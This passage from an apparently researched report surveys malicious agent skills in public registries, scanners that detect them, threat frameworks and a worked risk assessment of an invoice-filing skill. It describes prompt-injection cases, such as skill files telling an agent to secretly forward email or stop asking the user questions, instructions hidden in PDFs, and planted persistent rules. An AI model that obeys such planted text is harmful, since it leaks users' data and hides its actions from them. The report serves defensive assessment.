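The number of malicious skills more than doubled in those two weeks, but their share of the registry fell from 11.9% to about 7.7% because ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills. Dividing a count from one day by a registry size from another can easily produce a wrong rate. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco for more than 800 malicious skills, "roughly 20%" of ClawHub. This implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, less than half its size when Koi reported a similar number of malicious skills. No one can calculate a rate from Antiy's 1,184 packages without the number of harmless packages in the same history. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, cites another early estimate by Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed.

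### A few accounts behind most of the malware

One campaign accounts for nearly all of Koi's first count. Without it, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. A single publisher made 85 of the 157 skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, using one template to imitate 85 brands. Without that publisher, the paper's rate would be 0.07%. With both excluded, the two rates differ by a factor of about three instead of about 75.

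Antiy's count is similarly concentrated, with two of its 12 accounts responsible for 90% of the malicious packages. One person's uploads can therefore change a registry's rate several-fold in a few days, and last month's rate may be a poor guide to the skill that someone installs today. These mass campaigns are also relatively easy to recognise once somebody has found the first copy, since all 85 brand imitations shared 26 identical lines.

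### Harm in text and harm in code

Most of the harmful content in confirmed malicious skills is in the instruction file, SKILL.md. *Do Not Mention This to the User* reports 632 separate problems in the 157 skills, with 84.2% in SKILL.md, 8.5% in scripts, and the rest in settings files and other places.

But harmful text often serves a familiar purpose, such as downloading and running outside code or collecting credentials. At least half of all the problems were in SKILL.md and belonged to these other classes, since only 33.1% were attempts to manipulate the agent, hide instructions from the user or get data out through the agent's own instructions. The most common pattern was running a script from the internet, at 25.2%.

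*MalSkillBench* (2026) found even less variety in malicious skills from ClawHub, where 607 of the 703 studied (86.3%) relied on a fake prerequisite that the user or agent had to install first. The study describes most of the sample as ordinary supply-chain abuse in a new setting. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) confirmed 131 malicious skills. Of these, 82 hid their payload behind a benign cover story, including 34 malicious installers.

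A smaller group of skills instructs the agent to act against its user. The January 2026 study puts 16 of its 157 skills in this group, not counting eight that combine manipulation with outside code. One email skill told the agent to copy messages to an outside address without asking or telling the user. Another skill told the agent not to use its tool for asking the user questions. Package managers don't follow written instructions like these, so scanners built for packages don't look for them.

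A skill without scripts isn't necessarily safe. *Agent Skills in the Wild* flagged 24.2% of such skills, compared with 40.6% of skills with scripts. The paper describes skills with scripts as 2.12 times more likely to have a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. They were about 1.7 times as likely to be flagged. Because most skills have no scripts, text-only skills still made up about four-fifths of all those flagged.

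### How scanners examine a skill

A rule-based scanner searches a skill's files for known patterns, such as code that reads a password file or a sentence telling the agent to ignore earlier instructions. It is fast and gives the same answer each time, but it can't determine what the matching code or text is for. The rules in *Agent Skills in the Wild* found 91.2% of the vulnerable skills in a set of 200 that researchers had labelled by hand, and 71.4% of the alerts were correct.

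A model-based scanner gives the files to a language model and asks for a verdict. It can flag a request to summarise the user's private keys as harmful even though the request contains no suspicious code. When the researchers added language models to their rules, the share of correct alerts rose to 86.7%, but the scanner found only 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. Verdicts on the same candidates matched across three runs in 94.5% of cases, and across three wordings of the question in 91.0%.

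Both kinds of scanner are static, meaning they read a skill without running it. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that disguised skills often pass static scanners.

A run-time scanner runs the skill in a sandbox and records its actions. Researchers used this method long before agent skills existed. According to *Beyond Maliciousness*, one system tested 48,332 browser extensions, and another ran 30,801 voice-assistant skills in 2020. An agent skill is harder to test because the sandbox needs an agent to follow its instructions, and the agent may refuse or take a different approach. The scanner in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) therefore records the actions the sandbox blocked as well as those it carried out, so an attempted theft leaves evidence even if it fails.

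Some scanners also analyse a skill's text and code together. A simple way to do this is to compare the skill's description with its behaviour. In the January 2026 study, 73.2% of the malicious skills did something that two researchers could not have inferred from the public description, most often contacting an undisclosed address. A scanner can make this comparison before installation, by following data from the instructions into the scripts as Zhao and colleagues' tool does, or while the skill runs.

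### What SkillDetonate detects

SkillDetonate, the run-time scanner that Ji and colleagues built, tracks data through the agent as well as through ordinary programs. Suppose it tests a version of invoice-filing that steals passwords. When the agent opens a password file, the sandbox replaces the password with a unique label. The label may then pass through the agent's context into a script, and from there into another file. If data from that file goes to an address the tester has not approved, SkillDetonate reports a leak. It also reports a skill that writes outside the permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source. If the skill creates new instructions while running, SkillDetonate gives them to the agent too.

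Tracking where data goes mainly prevents false alarms. Without it, the detection rate on synthetic skills fell only from 96.7% to 95.8%, but the false alarm rate rose from 2% to 16%. Many harmless skills read a sensitive file or use the internet, so the scanner needs evidence that a skill sent the file's contents over the internet.

The tester still has to decide which files are sensitive. SkillDetonate's examples include private keys and credential files. If the tester left out supplier invoices, the sandbox would report that they didn't exist, and a skill that stole only invoices would probably pass.

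SkillDetonate detected 97% of attacks in the synthetic test, which used three versions each of 150 malicious skills. It detected 87% of 622 real malicious skills. The researchers left out 81 of the original 703 real skills because they could not reproduce them in a Linux sandbox. Counting those 81 as misses would lower the rate to about 77%.

Most of the misses among real skills happened because the test agent read the harmful instruction but did not follow it. In other cases, the attacker's server was no longer running or the skill needed an account that the researchers had not set up. A different agent on the bookkeeper's laptop might follow the instruction that the test agent ignored.

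Rules can still do better on known malware. On the real skills in their original form, Cisco's scanner detected 98.6% and SkillDetonate 87.6%. On the original synthetic skills, Cisco's scanner detected 64% and SkillDetonate 98%. A likely reason for the difference is that most of the real skills came from a few campaigns that repeated the same trick. Cisco's scanner is also faster, taking about 21 seconds per skill compared with 153 for SkillDetonate. Testing 98,380 skills one after another with SkillDetonate would take 174 days, though a registry could run many tests at once.

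### Why most alerts can be false

A scanner with 97% detection and 2% false alarms can still produce mostly false alerts if malicious skills are rare. The share of alerts that are correct is

d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p)),

where d is the detection rate, f is the share of harmless skills that set off an alert, and p is the share of all skills that are malicious. The following example uses SkillDetonate's synthetic results with two of the published counts.

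| | skills.rest and SkillsMP, January 2026 | ClawHub, around 1 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All skills | 98,380 | 2,857 |
| Malicious skills | 157 | 341 |
| Malicious skills flagged | 152 | 331 |
| Harmless skills flagged | 1,964 | 50 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 7% | 87% |
| Malicious skills missed | 5 | 10 |

If the bookkeeper got invoice-filing from SkillsMP and this scanner flagged it, the skill would still probably be harmless. The alert would raise the chance that the skill is malicious from about 1 in 630 to 1 in 14, which is enough to justify reading it but not accusing its author. The same alert on ClawHub during ClawHavoc would have been strong evidence of malware.

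The share of alerts that are correct depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. If SkillDetonate detected only 87% of malicious skills, that share would still be between 6% and 7% at the lower base rate. But the 2% false-alarm rate comes from three alerts among 150 harmless test skills, which were apparently 50 skills in three versions each. Even if all 150 were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 5.7%, which would put the share of correct alerts between about 3% and 18%. Real registries also contain security tools and other unusual but harmless skills, which may set off false alarms more often than the test skills did.

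The search that found the 157 confirmed cases shows the same effect in practice. Only 3.7% of the 4,287 skills selected by the static stage were malicious, compared with 20.6% of the 762 that behaved suspiciously in the sandbox. The study reports that 99.6% of its positive results were correct, but it measured this on a test set in which half the skills were malicious. Comparing scanners on such figures requires knowing what share of each test set was malicious.

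Using several scanners doesn't automatically solve the problem, because they often disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Rivera, Appel and Paz) compared three scanner families on 67,453 ClawHub skills. Any two of them agreed on at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged, and all three flagged only 0.69% of the whole collection. A registry that acted on every alert would have to investigate many more skills, while one that waited for all three to agree could miss malware that only one detects. The study didn't try to establish how many skills were malicious, so it can't show which scanner was right.

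A clean result is more often correct, again largely because malicious skills are rare. In the example, about 1 in 20,000 unflagged skills would be malicious at the lower base rate and about 1 in 240 at the higher one. The result also depends on what the test agent did, and it no longer applies once the skill's content changes. *The Devil Wears Markdown* warns that one sandbox run without a malicious action isn't enough to call a skill benign.

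## Frameworks for assessing an extension, applied to one example

A scanner reports on an extension's files or on one run of it. An assessor still has to decide which attackers matter to a particular user and how much risk is acceptable, and several published frameworks are meant to help. The frameworks differ in the adversaries they cover and in what they examine, from a single skill to a whole application. Two assessors who correctly follow different frameworks could therefore reach different conclusions about invoice-filing.

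### Attacks between plugins, users and the platform

Iqbal and colleagues developed their framework for ChatGPT plugins in 2023, before MCP and skills existed. They first listed what each party could do. A plugin's developer could update the plugin and controlled the server that ran it. The platform reviewed plugins and passed data to them, and the user installed plugins and wrote requests. The researchers then worked out how each party could use these abilities to attack the others, and grouped the attacks by the attacker's goal and by the pair of attacker and victim.

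To keep the list realistic, the researchers read the published files of the plugins in the store and tried out those that seemed capable of an attack. They revised the list when they found a new attack or when an expected one didn't work. A plugin could serve as an example even if its developer meant no harm, since a bug or a vague description can expose users in the same way. The framework therefore gives designers a list of possible attacks to prioritise, and doesn't measure how many plugins are malicious.

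An assessor applying the same pairs to invoice-filing would have to consider attacks by one extension on another, such as an unrelated tool using its description to change how the agent files invoices. The framework fits less well when a supplier sends a harmful PDF. Iqbal and colleagues allow for an outsider who takes over one of the three parties, but this supplier only has to send an email. They designed the framework so that others could add parties, and a document's author is an obvious addition for agents that read strangers' files.

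### Nineteen scenarios for skills

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li et al.) divides a skill's life into four phases. In creation, an author writes the skill. In distribution, a registry publishes it. In deployment, a user installs it and the host grants it authority. In execution, an agent loads it and acts on it. The phases form a cycle because each update goes back to distribution, while the approval that earlier users gave to the old content stays in force.

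The researchers collected attacks from research papers, vulnerability records, company reports and registry notices. Separately, they worked out which attacks the format's design makes possible, whether or not anyone had reported them. The combined list has nineteen scenarios in seven categories, and they classified each scenario by origin, evidence and remedy. A scenario originates in the skills specification, in a choice the specification leaves to hosts, or in how registries and other channels distribute skills. The evidence for it is strong, consists of a documented case or demonstration, or is only an inference from the design. The remedy is available now, requires a change to the specification, or remains an open problem.

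| Scenario | Origin | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Supply chain compromise** | | | |
| 1.1 Name that imitates a popular skill | Distribution | Strong | Available |
| 1.2 Inflated downloads and ratings | Distribution | Strong | Available |
| 1.3 Takeover of an honest author's repository | Distribution | Demonstrated | Available |
| 1.4 Reference to a package that doesn't exist | Distribution | Demonstrated | Available |
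| 1.5 Copies that survive a skill's removal | Distribution | Demonstrated | Open |
| **2. Consent abuse** | | | |
| 2.1 Authority beyond the declared scope | Specification | Strong | Change to specification |
| 2.2 New content under an old approval | Specification | Demonstrated | Change to specification |
| 2.3 Declared limit that some hosts ignore | Specification | Inferred | Change to specification |
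| **3. Prompt injection** | | | |
| 3.1 Harmful instructions in SKILL.md | Specification | Strong | Open |
| 3.2 Harmful instructions in retrieved content | Specification | Strong | Available |
| **4. Code execution** | | | |
| 4.1 Malicious script | Host | Strong | Available |
| 4.2 Dependency that turns malicious later | Distribution | Demonstrated | Available |
| 4.3 Code fetched from a web address | Specification | Demonstrated | Change to specification |
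| **5. Data theft** | | | |
| 5.1 Saved credentials | Host | Strong | Change to specification |
| 5.2 Secrets in environment variables | Host | Inferred | Change to specification |
| 5.3 A project's source code | Host | Demonstrated | Change to specification |
| **6. Persistence** | | | |
| 6.1 Rules planted in standing instructions | Host | Demonstrated | Available |
| 6.2 Altered host settings | Host | Strong | Available |
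| **7. Spread between agents** | | | |
| 7.1 Instructions passed on to other agents | Specification | Inferred | Change to specification |

Six of the seven scenarios that originate in the specification currently have no remedy, compared with four of the other twelve. This comparison helps an assessor see who has to act. For example, the bookkeeper's firm can pin a PDF library today, but it can't make every host enforce a skill's declared scope.

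Data theft originates in the host, but addressing it requires a change to the specification, because a host can't easily tell theft from ordinary work unless the skill must declare which files and addresses it needs. Li and colleagues cite a February 2026 test in which the security company Mitiga published a skill on skills.sh that posed as a testing utility. The skill sent a project's entire source code to an outside server within four user interactions, and the audit log stayed empty. Someone monitoring the agent would have needed a description of the skill's normal behaviour to recognise the transfer as theft.

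The evidence marks need some checking. Li and colleagues support scenario 3.1 partly by citing *Agent Skills in the Wild* as finding that prompt injection was the most common class of vulnerability, but that study found it was the least common. The experiments in *Skill-Inject* are still enough to justify the mark. For scenario 1.4, Li and colleagues write that attackers registered the invented package names, but it was Eriksen who registered react-codeshift.

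Some scenarios also overlap. A script that steals saved passwords belongs under both 4.1 and 5.1, so the number of scenarios that apply to a skill doesn't measure its risk. None of the nineteen scenarios covers a careless script by an honest author, which was the main subject of the separate study of ClawHub.

### OWASP's two lists

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of security risks in web applications, has published two lists for agents. In December 2025, Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025) announced the release of the broader one, which covers whole applications built around an agent. According to Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026), the risks on that list include goal hijacking, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, and insecure communication between agents.

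OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) is closer to the bookkeeper's problem. It rates malicious skills and supply chain compromise as critical risks. The high risks are over-privileged skills, insecure metadata, weak isolation and unsafe deserialisation (turning stored data back into program objects in a way that can run an attacker's code). The medium risks are update drift, poor scanning, lack of governance and reuse across platforms. The detailed entries give attack scenarios, known cases and remedies, which makes the list easier to use than a research paper.

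But the ratings are the same for everyone. Update drift is rated only a medium risk, although the attackers on skills.sh relied on people keeping skills whose content later changed. Poor scanning and lack of governance are missing defences rather than attacks, so an assessor must still decide what could happen without them. No entry's title mentions harmful content in a document that an honest skill reads, though this may be the most likely attack on invoice-filing.

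OWASP's main remedies for malicious skills are signing and registry scanning. Li and colleagues point out that a signature shows who wrote a skill but not what the author intends. Signing would help against tampering with an honest author's skill, but a malicious author can sign malware. The signature should also cover the skill's whole folder. OWASP's sample program checks a single file, so it would miss a change to invoice-filing's script.

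The sample of a secure Claude Code skill is even less useful. It is a settings file in which the skill's author turns on a sandbox and requires a signature. The skills format doesn't define these fields, and a malicious author would leave them out anyway.

OWASP's skills list is still a draft. OWASP (2026) labelled its project page version 1.0-2026 in March, but the June edition is version 0.5, so an assessor should record the date as well as the version number. OWASP's *Interactive Risk Assessment Tool* turns the list into ten questions, and OWASP advises users to add a professional review.

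### Questions about the host and the registry

Some of the risk to invoice-filing's users comes from design decisions in the host or the registry. A scan of the skill can't reveal these decisions, so the assessor has to look them up or test them.

One such decision is whether a deleted name can be reused. Suppose a registry releases deleted names after 90 days, and invoice-filing's author deletes the skill in June. A stranger can register the name in September. If the bookkeeper's host recorded only the name and version, it could install the stranger's skill on her new laptop and treat it as the one she had approved. The host could prevent this by recording a content hash, or the registry could prevent it by never reusing names.

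The assessor should also find out where the host looks for a skill. If it searches several catalogues, someone may be able to publish a different skill under the same name in another catalogue, as in dependency confusion. Some hosts might fall back on a general package registry when they don't find the skill. The safest design ties each installed skill to one source and stops if that source doesn't have it.

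Updates raise similar questions. When a new version requires another password or tool, the host could ask the user again or apply the change silently. The registry could hold back new versions for a day or two so scanners can examine them. If the registry discovers malware, it may or may not be able to notify the people who installed it. It also matters whether moderators can withdraw one version without hiding everything by the same author. If they can't, a single stolen account could cause users to lose several legitimate skills.

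The bookkeeper should be able to see which descriptions the host has loaded into the context and remove any she no longer needs. The host can also limit the length of descriptions and strip invisible characters from them, but neither measure stops a harmful instruction written in plain words.

### The DY-Skill attacker

In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026) tries to prove that a skill stays within the permissions it declares. The proof starts from the Dolev–Yao model, a standard way to study security protocols, in which the attacker controls the whole network and can read, change, forge and block messages but can't break the encryption.

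In Bhardwaj's version, called DY-Skill, the supply chain takes the place of the network and the messages are skill packages:

m = (name, version, payload, capabilities).

The payload is the skill's code and configuration, and the capabilities are the permissions it declares. The attacker can intercept, modify or block a package on its way to a user, and can add or alter entries in a registry. The attacker can also create a skill with false declarations, but can't forge other people's signatures. Everything the attacker learns is added to a set K, which never shrinks.

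Bhardwaj's maximality theorem states that a DY-Skill attacker can do anything to the supply chain that another attacker in this formal setting could do. The proof compares the two attackers step by step. Both start out knowing all the public skills. Whenever the other attacker acts, the DY-Skill attacker uses the matching operation, such as intercepting a package when the other reads one. The DY-Skill attacker's knowledge, K, therefore always includes everything the other attacker knows, and the two attackers produce the same visible effects. So any defence that stops the DY-Skill attacker would also stop every other attacker in this setting.

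The proof considers six types of action and provides one operation for each, so the result depends heavily on how Bhardwaj defines an attacker. None of the six operations sends an invoice, which is not a skill package, so even the most powerful attacker in the model cannot do something that every supplier can. Bhardwaj's list of attack types includes harmful instructions in a tool's results, but the attacker in the formal model can produce them only by tampering with a skill.

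### What the confinement theorem proves

The second part of the work concerns the skill itself. Bhardwaj distinguishes eight resources: files, the network, environment variables, the shell, other skills, the clipboard, the browser and databases. A skill has one of four levels of access to each, in the order

NONE < READ < WRITE < ADMIN.

Bhardwaj's program, SkillFortify, infers the levels from signs in the skill's files. A web address implies at least READ for the network, and a shell command implies WRITE for the shell. The program then compares the inferred level I(r) for each resource r with the declared level D(r). The violations are

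V = {r : I(r) > D(r)}.

According to the confinement theorem, if V is empty, no operation in the skill's code needs more access than the skill declares. Bhardwaj proves this for a single operation and then for sequences, branches and loops, which combine operations without adding new ones.

Suppose that invoice-filing declares only WRITE access to files.

| Resource | Declared | Inferred | Violation? |
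|---|---|---|---|
| Files | WRITE | WRITE | No |
| Shell | NONE | WRITE, since the instructions run a script | Yes |
| Network | NONE | READ, since they link to a setup page | Yes |

The author can remove both violations by declaring the extra access. The theorem then applies, but it offers the bookkeeper little protection. "Files" is a single resource, so the model doesn't distinguish invoices from saved passwords. A version of the skill that read her passwords and sent them out in a web address could have the same three levels and no violations. SkillFortify also searches for suspicious patterns and might catch this version, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

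The proof also assumes that a skill declares its permissions, which the format doesn't require. It assumes that SkillFortify finds every operation, but SkillFortify misses commands that a program assembles while running. A second theorem covers behaviour at run time, but it assumes an escape-proof sandbox that checks every action. Bhardwaj presents that sandbox as a design for future work.

Neither theorem covers how a model interprets text. Bhardwaj acknowledges this limit, noting that different models, or the same model on different runs, may follow an instruction differently. If a sentence in SKILL.md leads the agent to email the ledger to a stranger, SkillFortify can report it only if the wording contains something it recognises. The guarantee applies mainly to the part of a skill that most resembles an ordinary package.

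### The 540-skill test

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 computer-generated skills, half of them malicious. It flagged 250 of the 270 malicious skills (92.6%) and none of the harmless ones. It caught every example of six of the thirteen attack types, including reverse shells and cryptocurrency mining. It caught 21 of 24 prompt injections and 4 of 8 imitated names, but none of the 8 cases of dependency confusion, which it can't recognise without a list of known packages.

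Bhardwaj built both the tool and the test. The malicious skills imitate published incidents that also supplied many of the tool's search patterns, and each contains only one type of attack. The harmless skills were designed to contain nothing suspicious, whereas many real harmless skills use the network and run commands. Bhardwaj acknowledges that real installations would be a harder test, and didn't run other scanners on the same skills.

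Even on this test, 270 harmless skills are too few to show that false alarms are very rare. Bhardwaj's 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 1.4%. At that rate, only about 10% of alerts would be correct if malicious skills were as rare as on skills.rest and SkillsMP, where 157 were found among 98,380 skills.

The detection rate is also not evidence for the proofs, because simple pattern matching found all 250 skills and Bhardwaj's analysis of how data flows through a skill added none. Bhardwaj reports this as a negative result but still claims in the introduction that combining the two methods finds attacks that patterns alone miss. Bhardwaj also credits the theorem with the lack of false alarms in one passage, but later explains correctly that it limits what the analysis can miss, not what it can wrongly report.

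SkillFortify also gives each skill a trust score, a weighted sum of signals about its origin, behaviour, community and history. Bhardwaj proves that more positive evidence never lowers the score, so if that evidence includes download counts, an attacker can fake downloads with no risk of lowering it. The score also falls when nobody maintains a skill, from 0.85 to 0.14 in 180 days with the default settings. This may be reasonable for an MCP server, but a page of instructions about a firm's writing style doesn't become dangerous just because nobody edits it.

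The program can also produce an inventory of the installed skills. Bhardwaj intends this to help firms follow the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU's AI Act, which both address risks from third-party components.

### The frameworks compared

| Framework | Adversary | What it examines | What the assessor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iqbal and colleagues | Plugins, users and the platform, each against the others | A platform with plugins | Possible attacks by goal and by pair of parties |
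| Li and colleagues | Anyone who controls a skill, its dependencies or the content it fetches | A skill through four phases | Nineteen scenarios with origin, evidence and remedy |
| OWASP's list for applications | Varies by risk | A whole agent application | Ten risks |
| OWASP's list for skills | Mainly malicious publishers and people who take over accounts | Skills, registries and the organisation that uses them | Ten risks with severity and remedies |
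| Bhardwaj | The DY-Skill attacker | A skill's files and declared permissions | Violations and a trust score |

None of these results is a decision about one skill on one laptop. For that, the assessor has to add the setting.

### Assessing invoice-filing

Suppose the bookkeeper's host requires her approval for every action except reading files. It has no sandbox, and she has connected an email tool. Her firm has never heard of the skill's author.

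Besides her passwords and email account, the assets include the ledger and the suppliers' bank details, whose accuracy matters even more than their secrecy. If someone changes an account number, the firm can lose money without any data leaving the laptop.

Four kinds of adversary could reach these assets. The skill's author might be malicious. Someone else might take over the author's account, the PDF library or the setup page. Whoever wrote another extension might interfere through that extension's description. Anyone who knows the firm's email address can send it an invoice, which requires the least effort of the four.

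The reviewer then checks both routes to harm, the text and the code, and finds no sign of malice in either. The instruction file mentions only invoices and the ledger, and the setup page is harmless on the day of the review. The script reads a PDF and prints the supplier, date and amount.

The reviewer still finds four weaknesses. First, the PDF library has no fixed version. Second, the author can change the setup page. The security company AIR considers this problem widespread. Li and colleagues report that AIR found references to untrusted outside instructions in 17,822 of 142,836 published skills. Third, the agent puts the supplier's name, which comes from a stranger's PDF, into a shell command. Fourth, nothing checks whether an amount or a bank account is plausible before the agent uses it.

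The consent gap includes the two actions that would most help a thief, reading her passwords and sending email, and reading her passwords needs no prompt.

The firm can reduce these risks without the author's help. It can lock the PDF library, replace the setup page with a reviewed copy, check suppliers' names against its own list and have the host run the skill's commands without a shell. Once the library is on the laptop, a sandbox can block access to the network and to every file except the invoices and the ledger. The bookkeeper can also disconnect the email tool while she files invoices.

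A fraudulent invoice or a malicious library could still put a plausible but false amount in the ledger. The firm should therefore have someone compare a few ledger entries with the PDFs each month and, before paying into a new account, phone the supplier on a number the firm already has.

The reviewer can approve the skill on these conditions. The approval should name the content hash, library version, host and model, and lapse if any of them changes significantly. It would not cover a colleague who runs the skill without a sandbox.

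### What a package-only assessment would miss

A reviewer who treated invoice-filing as an ordinary package would examine the script, the library and the publisher. Those checks are necessary, but they would miss most of the problems that involve the agent.

| Finding | Would a package-only assessment report it? | Who covers it |
|---|---|---|
| The PDF library has no fixed version | Yes | Li and colleagues (4.2) and OWASP |
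| The library may have a known flaw | Yes | OWASP and the ClawHub study |
| The agent can read passwords and use her email account | Only that the script has her rights on the laptop | Li and colleagues (2.1) and OWASP |
| The setup page can change | Probably not, since it looks like documentation | Li and colleagues (3.2 and 4.3) |
| The description is in the context of every session | No | Li and colleagues (3.1) |
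| A PDF can contain instructions for the agent | No | Li and colleagues (3.2) |
| A supplier's name can run as a command in the agent's shell | No | The ClawHub study |
| A planted rule can survive the skill's removal | No | Li and colleagues (6.1) and OWASP |

A good package reviewer might notice some of the other problems, for instance by reading SKILL.md out of curiosity, but no step of the package method requires it.

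An assessor who used only one agent framework would also miss some risks. The nineteen scenarios would not reveal the dangerous supplier name, because it is neither a malicious script nor an instruction to the model. An assessor using only SkillFortify would see the setup page listed as network access, with no warning that its content can change.

The frameworks also disagree about remedies. OWASP recommends pinning installed skills by hash now, whereas Li and colleagues classify content that changes after approval as a problem that needs a new specification. Both positions are reasonable, because a careful firm can compare hashes itself, but most users won't, and only a requirement on hosts would protect them. The disagreement over harmful instructions in SKILL.md is harder to reconcile. Li and colleagues treat them as one of the two open problems, while Bhardwaj's proof doesn't cover how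 they are interpreted, so a SkillFortify certificate shouldn't reassure anyone about scenario 3.1.

### Do long threat lists help anyone set priorities?

A small firm with only an afternoon to spare doesn't need to address each of the nineteen scenarios and ten risks separately, because some don't apply to its setting and many of the others share a remedy. The lists don't rank the threats for a particular user, and treating every entry as equally urgent would waste time.

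Scenario 2.3 does not apply to invoice-filing because the skill declares no limit on its tools, and 7.1 does not apply because the firm has only one agent. Scenario 1.5 matters only if someone later discovers that the skill is malicious. If the ledger and invoices replace source code in 5.3, sixteen scenarios remain, and seven measures address them.

| Measure | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Check the publisher's identity and ignore download counts | 1.1, 1.2 |
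| Read the instructions and the script | 3.1, 4.1 |
| Pin the skill's folder by hash | 1.3, 2.2 |
| Check the PDF library's name and lock its version with a hash | 1.4, 4.2 |
| Replace the setup page with a reviewed copy | 4.3 |
| Use a sandbox without network access, passwords or the email tool | 2.1, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 6.1, 6.2 |
| Check suppliers, amounts and new bank accounts | 3.2 |

These measures reduce the risks but don't eliminate them. They also don't replace running the script without a shell, a precaution that none of the nineteen scenarios would have led to.

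The firm can order the work by cost. If a measure costs c and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss exceeds

p = c / L.

Suppose the bookkeeper's time costs $40 an hour and a malicious PDF library would cost the firm $50,000. Locking the library takes ten minutes, or about $7, so it pays off if the chance of a malicious release reaching her is above roughly 1 in 7,500. Setting up the sandbox takes two hours, or $80, and pays off above 1 in 625. Having a programmer read the library's entire source code for $1,600 pays off only above about 1 in 31.

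Nobody knows the true probability, but the firm doesn't need a precise figure to see that it should lock the library first and probably never read all of its code. This calculation understates the case for the sandbox, which also limits the damage from a malicious script or a harmful PDF. Checking new bank accounts takes only a phone call and guards against the easiest attack, so the firm should do it even if it stops using the agent.
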